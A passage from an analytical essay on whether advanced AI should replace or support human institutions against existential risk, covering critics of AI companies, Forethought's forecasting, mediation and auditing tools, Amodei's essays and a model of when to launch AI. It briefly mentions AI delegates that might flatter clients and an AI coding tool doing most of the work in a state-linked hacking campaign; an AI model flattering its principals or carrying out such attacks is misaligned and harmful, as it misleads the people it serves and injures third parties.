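These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically feasible, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would then qualify, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Anyone who accepts this definition cannot regard giving up dangerous technologies as safe. Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept it if asked,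 though they admit surveys on the subject are scarce.

Cremer and Kemp discuss AI as a remedy only briefly. Their main example is *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. Ord recommends research on aligned AGI, meaning AGI that pursues the aims people intend. Cremer and Kemp would also have considered a moratorium, transparency rules or consulting citizens. They suspect that the field treats new technology as unstoppable, leaving only the question of whether the good kind arrives first.

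They cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States used it during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed further research. This is a real case of restraint, but it is a weak guide to AI because armies gave up little when they stopped seeding clouds, whereas companies and governments expect AI to bring them great wealth and power.

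Cremer and Kemp have better evidence on what they call response risk, the danger that a measure against catastrophe will itself cause harm. Leaders have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. One study they cite found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers after natural disasters, even after accounting for the disasters' severity.

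They apply this to the worldwide surveillance in Bostrom's vulnerable-world paper. They call it his preferred solution, which overstates his position. But they note that the states, armed forces and technology firms that would run such a system create many of the dangers themselves. An AI guardian would face the same objection if those organisations built it.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens to decide which risks are worth taking, through surveys and through assemblies that deliberate before they vote. They give three reasons:

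- Everyone's future is at stake, so nobody should be left out without a compelling argument.
- Varied groups can solve problems better than uniform groups whose members are individually more accurate. They cite mathematical and computer models by Lu Hong and Scott Page, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore's extension of that work to democracy.
- Voters restrain leaders from extreme measures because they would suffer the results. Democracies prevent famines and make war less likely.

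This evidence suggests that democracies are good at avoiding rash acts, but people who hold the substitution view complain that institutions act too late. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping policies, as Cremer and Kemp report, but these do not bind a parliament, let alone a foreign government. Caution can also block a remedy. For example, many people think the public is too afraid of nuclear power, which produces very little carbon.

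### Moral judgement and the duty to answer

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that handing decisions to AI would damage people's ability to govern themselves. She compares today's AI systems to mirrors because they find patterns in records of what people have said and done and reflect them back. She takes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset the idea that people must keep making themselves by choosing what to value and who to become. If people let a system built from the past make those choices, they will tend to repeat the past, including its injustices. They will also lose the practice that teaches them moral judgement.

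The mirror comparison fits less well when an AI discovers a material or a proof that nobody had recorded. But Vallor's point about practice does not depend on that comparison, since citizens who always accepted a wise human ruler's verdict would also get out of practice. Her argument is compatible with using AI to design batteries, because nobody becomes a worse citizen by leaving chemistry to a machine, but it counts against letting AI decide which country should cut its emissions first.

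It also matters who answers for a mistake. When a minister makes a bad decision, members of parliament can question the minister and voters can remove the government. A machine loses nothing when it is wrong, but the people who bought it, switched it on and followed its advice can lose their jobs or money, and lawmakers can specify which of them is responsible. The critics are right where no law assigns that responsibility, or where nobody understands the system well enough to contest its decisions.

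Existing institutions are not always accountable either. When one country blocks a proposed agreement at a climate summit, people in other countries who will suffer from the warming cannot vote its government out. An AI that enforced an agreement under rules the participating governments could repeal might be easier to hold to account than the summit is. That depends on whether officials keep control in practice as well as in law.

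### What the owners gain

In O'Sullivan's account, the heads of AI companies present themselves as reluctant guardians. They warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity, insist that someone will build it anyway, and conclude that they should get there first. Each step favours large investments, light regulation and decisions by a few people. He adds that a forecast of AGI in five to twenty years is near enough to attract money but distant enough to delay accountability. Investors keep the profits if the breakthroughs come, but the public is left with much of the cost of the data centres if they don't.

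In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains how such promises can last. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can check it now and it keeps attracting money and attention. He connects deep hype with venture capital, which backs unprofitable firms in the hope of enormous growth. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also considers the promise of social transformation central to how AI companies appeal to investors.

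People can profit from true predictions, so these motives are a reason to check the forecasts but not to reject them. Some of the forecasts are specific enough to check. Hassabis's 2025 forecast, for example, will be wrong if AGI has not arrived by 2035.

The best evidence about power in O'Sullivan's essay comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman because of concerns about his candour. Many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board was supposed to put humanity before profit, but it could not remove an executive. However, Microsoft's influence came from its money and computers, and a large investor in an ordinary software company might have had as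 much influence.

O'Sullivan also argues that talk of superintelligence distracts governments from harm that AI already does, such as the constant monitoring of warehouse workers. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models, though he notes that it also dealt with civil rights and labour. Pérez-Urbina reports that the Trump administration soon replaced the order with a directive on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and publicly backed a $500 billion investment led by OpenAI. These actions fit the claim that promises about AI bring its owners money and freedom from rules much better than they fit the claim that fear of superintelligence distracts governments.

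Milton Mueller, a public policy scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, goes further in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) and calls AGI an illusion that distorts digital governance. Malone, who summarised the paper for Neuroscience News, reports that Mueller would replace the search for one giant AI law with focused rules, so that doctors regulate medical AI and lawyers deal with copyright. This approach keeps responsibility with people the public can identify. It offers less help with an AI arms race, which no profession is in charge of, or with a single system that does the work of many professions.

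### What AI executives write

Pérez-Urbina tested some of these complaints against what AI leaders have published. He listed 19 people with power over AI, mostly heads and technology chiefs of leading companies and partners in venture capital firms. He found 32 book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts in which they discussed technology's effects on society, all at least 750 words long and published since 2017. He then chose two texts by each of the seven people who had written most and most often: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

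He was looking for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. Solutionism is one of its four parts. The others are a habit of seeing social issues as technical ones, a conviction that technology beats every alternative, and a near-religious faith in its power. He labelled individual sentences for or against the doctrine, counted the labels per 1,000 words, and gave the more important ones double weight. Two scores follow:

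- adherence = points for the doctrine − points against it
- balance = the smaller of the two totals ÷ their sum

A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

The typical text moderately favoured the doctrine, but the authors differed widely. Both of Andreessen's texts were strongly one-sided in its favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily against it. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable source of progress. In 13 texts the author admitted some risk, then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The other text, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, admitted no risks. Five of the seven authors scored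 higher in their later text.

Pérez-Urbina also found a milder position, which he calls benign techno-optimism. Suleyman, in his 2024 essay on containing AI, and Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, have high hopes for AI but deny that technology brings progress by itself, and both propose non-technical remedies. Suleyman, for example, wants legal and political controls as well as technical ones. This position is quite different from the view that machines must take over because institutions have failed.

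The scoring has a serious weakness in that it cannot separate excessive trust from justified trust. An author who refutes a criticism of AI earns points for the doctrine whether or not the refutation is correct. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that, with two texts per author, a change in score may also reflect a different audience. The study omits Hassabis because he had published nothing that qualified. It supports the complaint that AI leaders tend to describe social problems as technical ones, but it cannot show that readers then make less effort, and Pérez-Urbina does not claim that it does.

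### If superintelligence is near

Several critics doubt that superintelligence or AGI can be built. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* finds no reason to be confident that superintelligence is possible. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI has neither a clear definition nor proven feasibility, and Hanna and Bender (2025) titled their critique *The Myth of AGI*. But AI has become far more capable since they wrote, and doubts about when advanced AI will arrive are now a poor reason to dismiss the view that it replaces human self-government.

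Another doubt is whether machines think. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputes a *Nature* commentary's claim that AGI had already arrived. He traces that claim to functionalism, which identifies a mind by what it does. But a system could design a cheap battery or run a ministry badly whether or not it thinks.

O'Sullivan says his case for democratic control does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives, and neither does Cremer and Kemp's. If it did arrive, the claim that people who hope for AI misdescribe the problem would lose force for energy and disease, because a superintelligence might invent remedies so cheap that little was left to fight over. The claim would lose much less force for disarmament. Governments might even be right to do less in some areas. For example, a government certain that cheap fusion was three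 years away would be right to cancel some expensive projects, but no government has that certainty. Accountability and ownership would matter more than they do now, because people would want to hand more decisions to a more capable system, and its owners could demand more in return.

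## The case for AI as an aid to institutions people still run

People who hold the substitution view or make the responsibility critique tend to treat AI as an alternative to human institutions. Those who hold the support view point out that many institutional failures have ordinary causes. Officials learn of a danger too late, or negotiators run out of time before they find terms everyone could accept. Governments turn down good agreements because they cannot tell whether the others would cheat. An AI could help with any of these problems even if it were far from superintelligent.

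### A false choice

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Considering only people who are already alive, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Some readers objected that this is a false choice, because it seems to assume that people either build a superintelligence that quickly solves their problems in medicine and government, or do without one and never become wiser or better at cooperating. But people could first use narrower AI to improve their own judgement, and decide later whether to build superintelligence.

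Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models cases in which medicine improves without superintelligence. In the online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not, all things considered, look only at existing people. Neither point quite answers the objection, which is more about judgement and cooperation than about medicine.

Supporters also expect the gains to build on one another. Suppose a civilisation has to make five decisions about dangerous technology, each with a 10% chance of disaster. Its chance of surviving all five would be about 59%. If better tools made each decision a fifth less risky than the one before, that chance would rise to about 71%. The improvement is possible only if the decisions come slowly enough for people to get better at making them in between.

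*AI for human reasoning for rationalists* describes AI tools for reasoning as a middle ground between teaching people one by one to think better and changing them with brain implants or genetic engineering, which will probably come too late. It advises builders to first ask what people reason badly about and then what software might help, because starting from what an AI agent can do leaves out most of the useful designs.

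Some people would combine the tools with a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep the safe AI they already have. The treaty would give institutions time to improve, but governments would have to cooperate on it before those improvements were made.

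### Forethought's three classes of tool

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has worked out the support view in the most detail. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today and describes three classes of AI tool that could reduce that risk.

| Class | What it helps people do | Examples |
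|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | See dangers coming and judge what to do | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with moral questions |
| Coordination | Reach agreements and keep them | Negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy |
| Risk-targeted | Reduce one particular danger | Automated AI safety research, information security, screening for pandemic viruses |

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a future in which anyone could get a forecast as easily as they search the web. The forecast would be as good as one from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptionally good record at predicting events. A health ministry might ask how likely a new virus is to reach the country within three months, with and without tests at the border.

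The ministry could judge the system by its record. A common method is to take the probability the system gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. A system that gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, and one that gave 90% to an event that did not happen scores 0.81. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a system with a much lower average is giving useful information. Forethought adds that rivals who trusted the same system might come to expect the same things. Two governments might then drop an arms race that each had joined because it overestimated the other. But a good record on elections and outbreaks may be little evidence that the system can predict a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

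Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes negotiations in which each party has an AI delegate that learns what the party wants and brings important questions back to it. The delegates talk through a neutral AI mediator, which can receive each side's secrets without passing them on.

Suppose a rich country would pay up to $10 billion for a poorer one to close its coal plants, and the poorer country would accept $6 billion. Any price in between would benefit both, but each hides its figure to avoid getting a worse price, and the talks may fail. A mediator that knew both figures could pick a price between them at random, so neither side could work out the other's figure from the result. The average price would be $8 billion.

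The mediator still depends on what the parties tell it. If the poorer country claimed to need $9 billion, the average price would rise to $9.5 billion. If the rich country also claimed it could pay only $7 billion, the mediator would find no deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining rule can prevent every such failure unless an outsider subsidises the deal. Forethought accepts this limit and aims for mediators with which parties seldom gain by lying. Comments on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, a forum version of the article, mention claims that the losses are small in practice. They also question one paper on the subject because it assumes that each side has only a few possible valuations, when real bargainers can have many.

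Forethought says that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes talks would need, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its client's real interests instead of flattering the client. It suggests practising on small disputes, such as disagreements over office temperature.

**Inspection.** Suppose two countries agree not to train AI systems above a certain size. Each wants to check the other's data centres, but neither will show foreign inspectors its models, because inspectors cannot forget what they have seen. In Forethought's design, the countries jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit. The auditor reads all the records and asks for any that seem to be missing. It then gives both countries yes-or-no answers, which reveal very little else, and says how confident it is that nobody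 hid or faked anything. Afterwards, its operators delete the records.

The secrets are safe only if both countries can confirm which program the auditor's computer is running and that it cannot send the records elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers ways to do this, including joint checks of hardware and code. A country could also cheat by giving the auditor fake records, so Forethought wants early prototypes that try to recognise a fake environment. It considers this tool technically difficult and would start with financial audits and supply chains.

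Forethought proposes using similar tools to check on governments. Britain's Post Office wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its Horizon accounting system showed losses that were not real. An AI could compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and alert an oversight body when they conflict, without letting anyone browse the records. But the scandal also happened because officials believed a computer over people, which is a reason to be careful with an automated auditor.

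Tools aimed at a specific risk can need less agreement. Some companies make DNA to order, and AI could help them spot a customer who is ordering parts of a dangerous virus. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. No US federal rule required suppliers to screen orders when he wrote it. Better software would help little if suppliers could choose not to use it, so even this tool depends on a government to require screening.

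### Why a few months could matter

Forethought doubts that anyone could bring a useful AI application forward by decades, because companies tend to build marketable products soon after they become possible. But it thinks people could bring one forward by months, or perhaps years if it has little commercial appeal.

A few months could change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose AI that could help an amateur make a pandemic virus arrives in April, and reliable screening arrives in July. The world would face the danger for three months without the defence. Speeding up screening by four months would put it in place a month before the danger. Likewise, if AI learns to do safety research before it takes over most other AI research, safety methods have a better chance of keeping up with the systems they are meant to make safe.

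Forethought suggests several ways to gain those months. People can collect training data, such as records of past decision-making mistakes, and design tests that developers will compete to pass. They can persuade AI companies to set aside computing power for safety work. They can also prepare ministries to use a tool as soon as it works, since leaving it unused for a year has much the same effect as getting it a year late.

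Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, answer three worries about this plan. Companies might build the same tools anyway, but they could take a year or two longer, and some useful tools would earn them little. New AI systems could make today's work obsolete, so builders should favour things that will last, such as good datasets. Work on these tools might also speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a negotiation tool would hardly do so, but they would count any such effect against automating research.

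Proponents of this approach would rather speed up good tools than slow down dangerous ones, largely because one group can build a tool alone, while a ban can fail if a single company ignores it. Bans also meet more opposition than useful tools do.

That argument applies better to building the tools than to using them. A ministry can consult a forecasting system without anyone else's consent, but an AI system for inspecting arms is useless until rival governments give it access. So the tools that bear most directly on collective action problems still need consent.

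Several groups have taken up the idea. The Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 to spend twelve weeks of 2025 on pilot projects. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes tools that flag misleading rhetoric, trace where a claim came from, or warn people who are about to do something they may regret. In Forethought's podcast *AI for civilizational sanity*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss how such tools could become a routine part of public life. Most of these tools are still designs, although researchers have tried a few, including AI mediators for group discussions.

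### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader proposal called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The name is short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". He wants to speed up work on technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and local energy supplies. He argues that people who can defend themselves have less need of a powerful ruler, and cites mountainous Switzerland as an example. If he is right, good defences would also weaken the case for the worldwide surveillance described in Bostrom's vulnerable-world paper.

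Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe their plan as a version of Buterin's approach that focuses on AI and existential risks. The two approaches differ more over trust. Buterin prefers protections that work without a central authority, but a confidential mediator or auditor is a kind of authority that somebody has to build and run. Buterin also goes beyond defence. In a 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments might need the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. That would require about as much international agreement as any ban.

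### What Amodei expects of AI in government

Dario Amodei shares much of the support view, and he has a financial interest in it because his company, Anthropic, sells AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he expects AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty, but sees "no strong reason to believe" that it will inherently favour democracy or peace. AI can help both sides in a conflict, and it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He concludes that people who want AI to favour democracy will have to fight for that.

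Amodei thinks AI could help democracies work better. Courts have to interpret vague phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", and judges do so inconsistently. Ordinary software cannot interpret such phrases, but AI can, and in a repeatable way. He would have AI assist judges rather than replace them, and he hopes researchers will be able to look inside the system for hidden bias. However, a consistent system can still be unfair. If every court used the same biased system, they would all make the same mistake, whereas biased judges at least disagree with one another.

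He also imagines an AI that finds every public benefit a person is entitled to and explains the rules, and other AIs that help citizens find common ground. He calls these ideas vague and possibly too utopian. The benefits assistant looks the most practical, because the law already defines who is entitled to what and officials could check its answers.

Amodei does not think governments should turn their economic policy over to an AI, even one able to run it. In the same essay, he suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might help poor countries grow by 10% a year if their governments chose to adopt them. Officials who adopted such systems could easily end up handing economic policy over to them without ever deciding to.

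Among countries, Dario Amodei favours an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI first and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. Backed by superior armed forces, the coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He expects the resulting race to produce AGI before anyone knows how to control it. The entente also fits poorly with self-government outside the coalition, because countries that must choose between accepting its terms and facing a much stronger opponent have little say in the rules.

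In his darker 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield the power AI will bring. This is a problem for the support view, because a tool can make an institution more capable without making it wiser. A police force with better surveillance will catch more criminals, but may also catch more of the government's opponents. Amodei therefore wants limits on what even democracies may do with AI, including a ban on mass surveillance of their own citizens. He also lists AI companies among those that might abuse power, and proposes starting with laws that require them to disclose risks.

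Some of these positions cost Anthropic money. Filters that block help with biological weapons account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models. Others benefit the company, such as chip controls, which hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei also says that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads both this essay and Bostrom's timing paper as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. That reading is a little unfair to Amodei, who wants to delay autocracies for a few years so that democracies can use the time to build AI more carefully.

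### Too late or too weak

People who hold the substitution view can reply that AI good enough to negotiate a treaty may arrive only shortly before AI that can do almost everything else. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei thought then that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. Governments are slow to adopt new software, and Forethought expects diplomats to start using these tools later than businesses.

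Supporters answer that this is a reason to start early, and perhaps to slow the most advanced work. Forethought argued in October 2026 that the United States had room to slow its AI research, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a lead of a few months. Without a slowdown, institutions may have very little time to use the tools before superintelligence arrives. But if the support view needs a slowdown, it can no longer claim as strongly that it works without consensus.

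The tools may also be too weak. An AI inspector can catch a country that breaks a climate treaty, but it cannot make an oil exporter sign one. Amodei expects only limited help from defences against biological attack, since a virus can spread faster than people respond. Even some people who consider superintelligence or unaided institutions a false choice concede that perhaps only a superintelligence could contain weapons that anyone can make.

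Tools that help institutions can be worth building even if they do not solve every problem. Screening DNA orders can prevent some attacks, and a somewhat better-informed government is less likely to rush a dangerous decision. An AI guardian could also come too late, since its makers would first have to learn how to keep its aims safe. Better forecasts and more reliable agreements could help them get more time for that if they needed it.

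### Who gets the better tools

Critics of AI companies worry that such tools will serve whoever can pay, and Forethought shares the concern. AI negotiation and arbitration could use a lot of computing power, so Forethought expects that, by default, they might help wealthy actors more and do less about the hardest problems facing whole societies. For example, a mining company with an excellent AI negotiator might reach a deal with a village that benefits both but gives the company nearly all the gain.

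The tools could also help people cooperate against everyone else. Forethought warned in 2025 that they might let small cliques gain power and keep it. It was especially wary of tools that make commitments binding. A government could program a weapon to fire unless its neighbours gave in, and the threat would be credible because nobody could call it off. Other governments would then want to make such threats first. Even a well-meant commitment could bind later generations to a choice people made before they were wise enough, leaving them unable to revise their own rules. The later sketches also list price-fixing, criminal networks and coups as dangers.

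Forethought replies that somebody will build these tools anyway, so careful people should influence the designs early. It also hopes that easier coordination will help the public resist such plots. This hope has some merit, because small groups with a clear interest already find it fairly easy to organise, while millions of consumers or voters do not. But a secure private channel is most useful to people with something to hide. Forethought is most confident about tools that work in the open, such as public discussion aids, and admits that it does not know which confidential tools would do more good than harm.

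Public money could make access more equal. Forethought wants governments and philanthropists to pay for tools whose benefits are too widely shared to attract investors. A court could also offer both sides of a case the same AI adviser. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* doubts Amodei's hope that the rich will give away much of their wealth. But Amodei also calls for progressive taxation, which could pay for such services without relying on generosity. Legislatures would have to pass these taxes, and the companies and investors taxed would have the best tools for lobbying against them.

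## Whether building advanced AI would lower total existential risk

People can agree that AI tools would help a court or a health ministry and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, because a system that prevents one catastrophe might cause another. The risk of catastrophe from other sources builds up for as long as people wait, while the risk from the transition to superintelligence falls if researchers use the wait to make AI safer. Damon Binder worked out how to balance these risks in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites as a minimalist treatment of the timing problem.

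### The best moment to launch

Suppose that background risk is a constant m a year. Launching advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe with probability p, and safety research lowers p at a rate of s a year. Suppose also that a successful launch ends all background risk. If people wait t years and then launch, humanity's chance of survival is:

survival = e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Another year of waiting costs a fraction m of the total. It also lowers p by about sp, which improves the chance of a good launch by a fraction sp/(1 − p). Waiting pays for as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so the best moment comes when they are equal:

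sp/(1 − p) = m, which gives p = m/(m + s)

The table applies this to an AI risk that starts at 10% and falls at 10% a year.

| Background risk per year | Share of it that AI removes | Launch when AI risk has fallen to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | All | 1.0% | 23 years |
| 1% | All | 9.1% | 1 year |
| 0.1% | Half | 0.5% | 30 years |
| 1% | Half | 4.8% | 7 years |

If background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting 23 years to launch advanced AI raises the chance of survival from 90% to about 97%. If it is 1% a year, the same wait lowers the chance to about 79%, and even the best wait improves on an immediate launch by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When AI removes only half the background risk, m, the formula uses m/2 instead, because the other half continues whether or not people launch and so is no reason to launch sooner.

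Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research is moving can therefore still differ by decades on when to launch, if they disagree about how dangerous the world is without AI or how much of that danger AI would remove. Slow and fast safety research can lead to similar waits. With background risk at 0.1%, the best wait is about 10 years if AI risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting gains so little, and about 8 years if it falls by 50% a year, because the safety work is soon done.

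In the model, a permanent ban on advanced AI can be the best choice only if background risk can fall to zero. If the yearly risk stays constant, a catastrophe will eventually happen, so any chance that AI ends the risk is better than none. But people can also lower the yearly background risk, m, by other means, such as arms control, and that makes the optimal delay longer.

The formula also assumes a single decision-maker who cares about everyone. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might put its own yearly risk at 1% when humanity's is 0.1%. It would then launch when AI risk fell to 9%, although waiting until it fell to 1% would be best for the world. Binder infers that publishing a safety technique could sometimes raise total risk, by making AI just safe enough that such a government decides to launch. If the government were going to launch anyway, the technique would still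 lower the risk.

### Estimates of the dangers

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years.

| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All sources, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

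Ord intended these figures only to show the right order of magnitude. In a passage that *Critical Review of The Precipice* quotes, he warns that the total is very sensitive to the few largest risks, which are among the least well understood.

AI makes up about 60% of Ord's total risk estimate. If the dangers are independent, the other sources together come to about 7.4% over the century, or a little under 0.08% a year. If AI risk starts at 10% and falls at 10% a year, the best wait under the timing model would be about 26 years. This is only an illustration, because Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI allows for the precautions he expects people to take and so does not measure the risk of a launch today.

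Later forecasters have mostly given lower figures for extinction. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the risk by 2100. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

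The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest comparable survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. This threshold is lower than Ord's, since humanity could recover from many such events. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, a scenario that already looks unlikely. If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the estimate is 10%, and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause.

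The same experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI in the slow scenario and about two-thirds in the rapid one. In the slow scenario, a 2% risk from AI that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of about 7%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. In the rapid scenario, a 10% risk from AI out of a 15% total also leaves 5%. Medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, and some respondents think AI is now involved in every route to catastrophe. But these figures give little sign that experts expect rapid AI progress to remove most other dangers this century, as the substitution view assumes.

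All estimates of existential risk are unreliable. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that some published forecasts differ by more than a factor of ten. It also describes a survey whose respondents rated a catastrophe from losing control of AI as more likely than a catastrophe from AI of any kind, even though the second includes the first. Such estimates are more useful for working out what a person's beliefs imply than for deciding when to launch advanced AI.

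### A remedy that is also the largest danger

By Ord's figures, all the other dangers add up to a 7.4% risk of catastrophe over the next hundred years, so launching an AI with a 10% risk of catastrophe to remove them would increase the total risk over that period. The two risks would be equal after about 137 years. Someone who cared only about the next century should therefore refuse, while someone who cared about the next ten thousand years could accept but would do better to wait. Waiting 26 years would add about 2% of background risk, but if safety research kept reducing the AI risk by 10% a year, that risk would fall below 1% in the same period. Concern for the distant future therefore supports building advanced AI eventually much more than it supports building it soon.

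Supporters of an early launch can reply that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so declining to build it would not avoid the transition risk, and a safe AI might be the best protection against an unsafe one. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if the leading developers cannot agree to wait. Unlike an asteroid, AI is dangerous only if people build it, and acting on the belief that somebody will build it tends to make that belief true, because each developer that does so gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

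A narrower system might offer a better trade-off. Vaccine-design software might remove a tenth of background risk while adding almost no transition risk, and people could use it immediately. By lowering m, it would also give them more time to work on the safety of stronger systems. The same reasoning supports building the tools Forethought proposes, provided that this does not bring more dangerous AI closer.

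### What AI is doing to other dangers now

The model treats background risk as separate from AI, but existing AI can change it. In a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but one of OpenAI's models had already done so by April 2025. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

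These are expert judgements, and an epidemic of that size would be far from existential. The judgements suggest that AI has raised biological risk and that known precautions could remove most of the increase. Better vaccines and earlier detection might eventually bring the risk below its original level.

AI helps both attackers and defenders in computer security. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. That August, AI systems in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

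The experts surveyed in 2026 expect attackers to gain more over the next few years. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Fraud does not threaten civilisation, so these losses are weak evidence about existential risk. Attacks on power grids or military systems matter more, and the forecasters named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure among the likeliest causes of an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion.

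Claims about how AI affects nuclear risk rest mostly on reasoning, because nobody can count the wars that AI has prevented or made more likely. AI that could track submarines might make a country fear losing its ability to retaliate, and AI warning systems might leave leaders less time to think. But AI could also help expose a false alarm by improving the analysis of satellite and radar data. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* describes an assessment that counts AI in military decision-making among the five biggest risk factors facing humanity. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their brief pledge included no way to verify compliance.

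If today's AI raised background risk from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, the best wait in the worked example would shrink from 23 years to about 7, so weaker AI would be a reason to build stronger AI sooner. Bostrom similarly expects that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, and he counts this in favour of short delays. But restricting the weaker systems would also reduce the risk, without the risks of building stronger ones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that very rapid progress would force the world to deal with many new challenges far faster than its institutions are designed to.

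### Does faster progress make the world safer?

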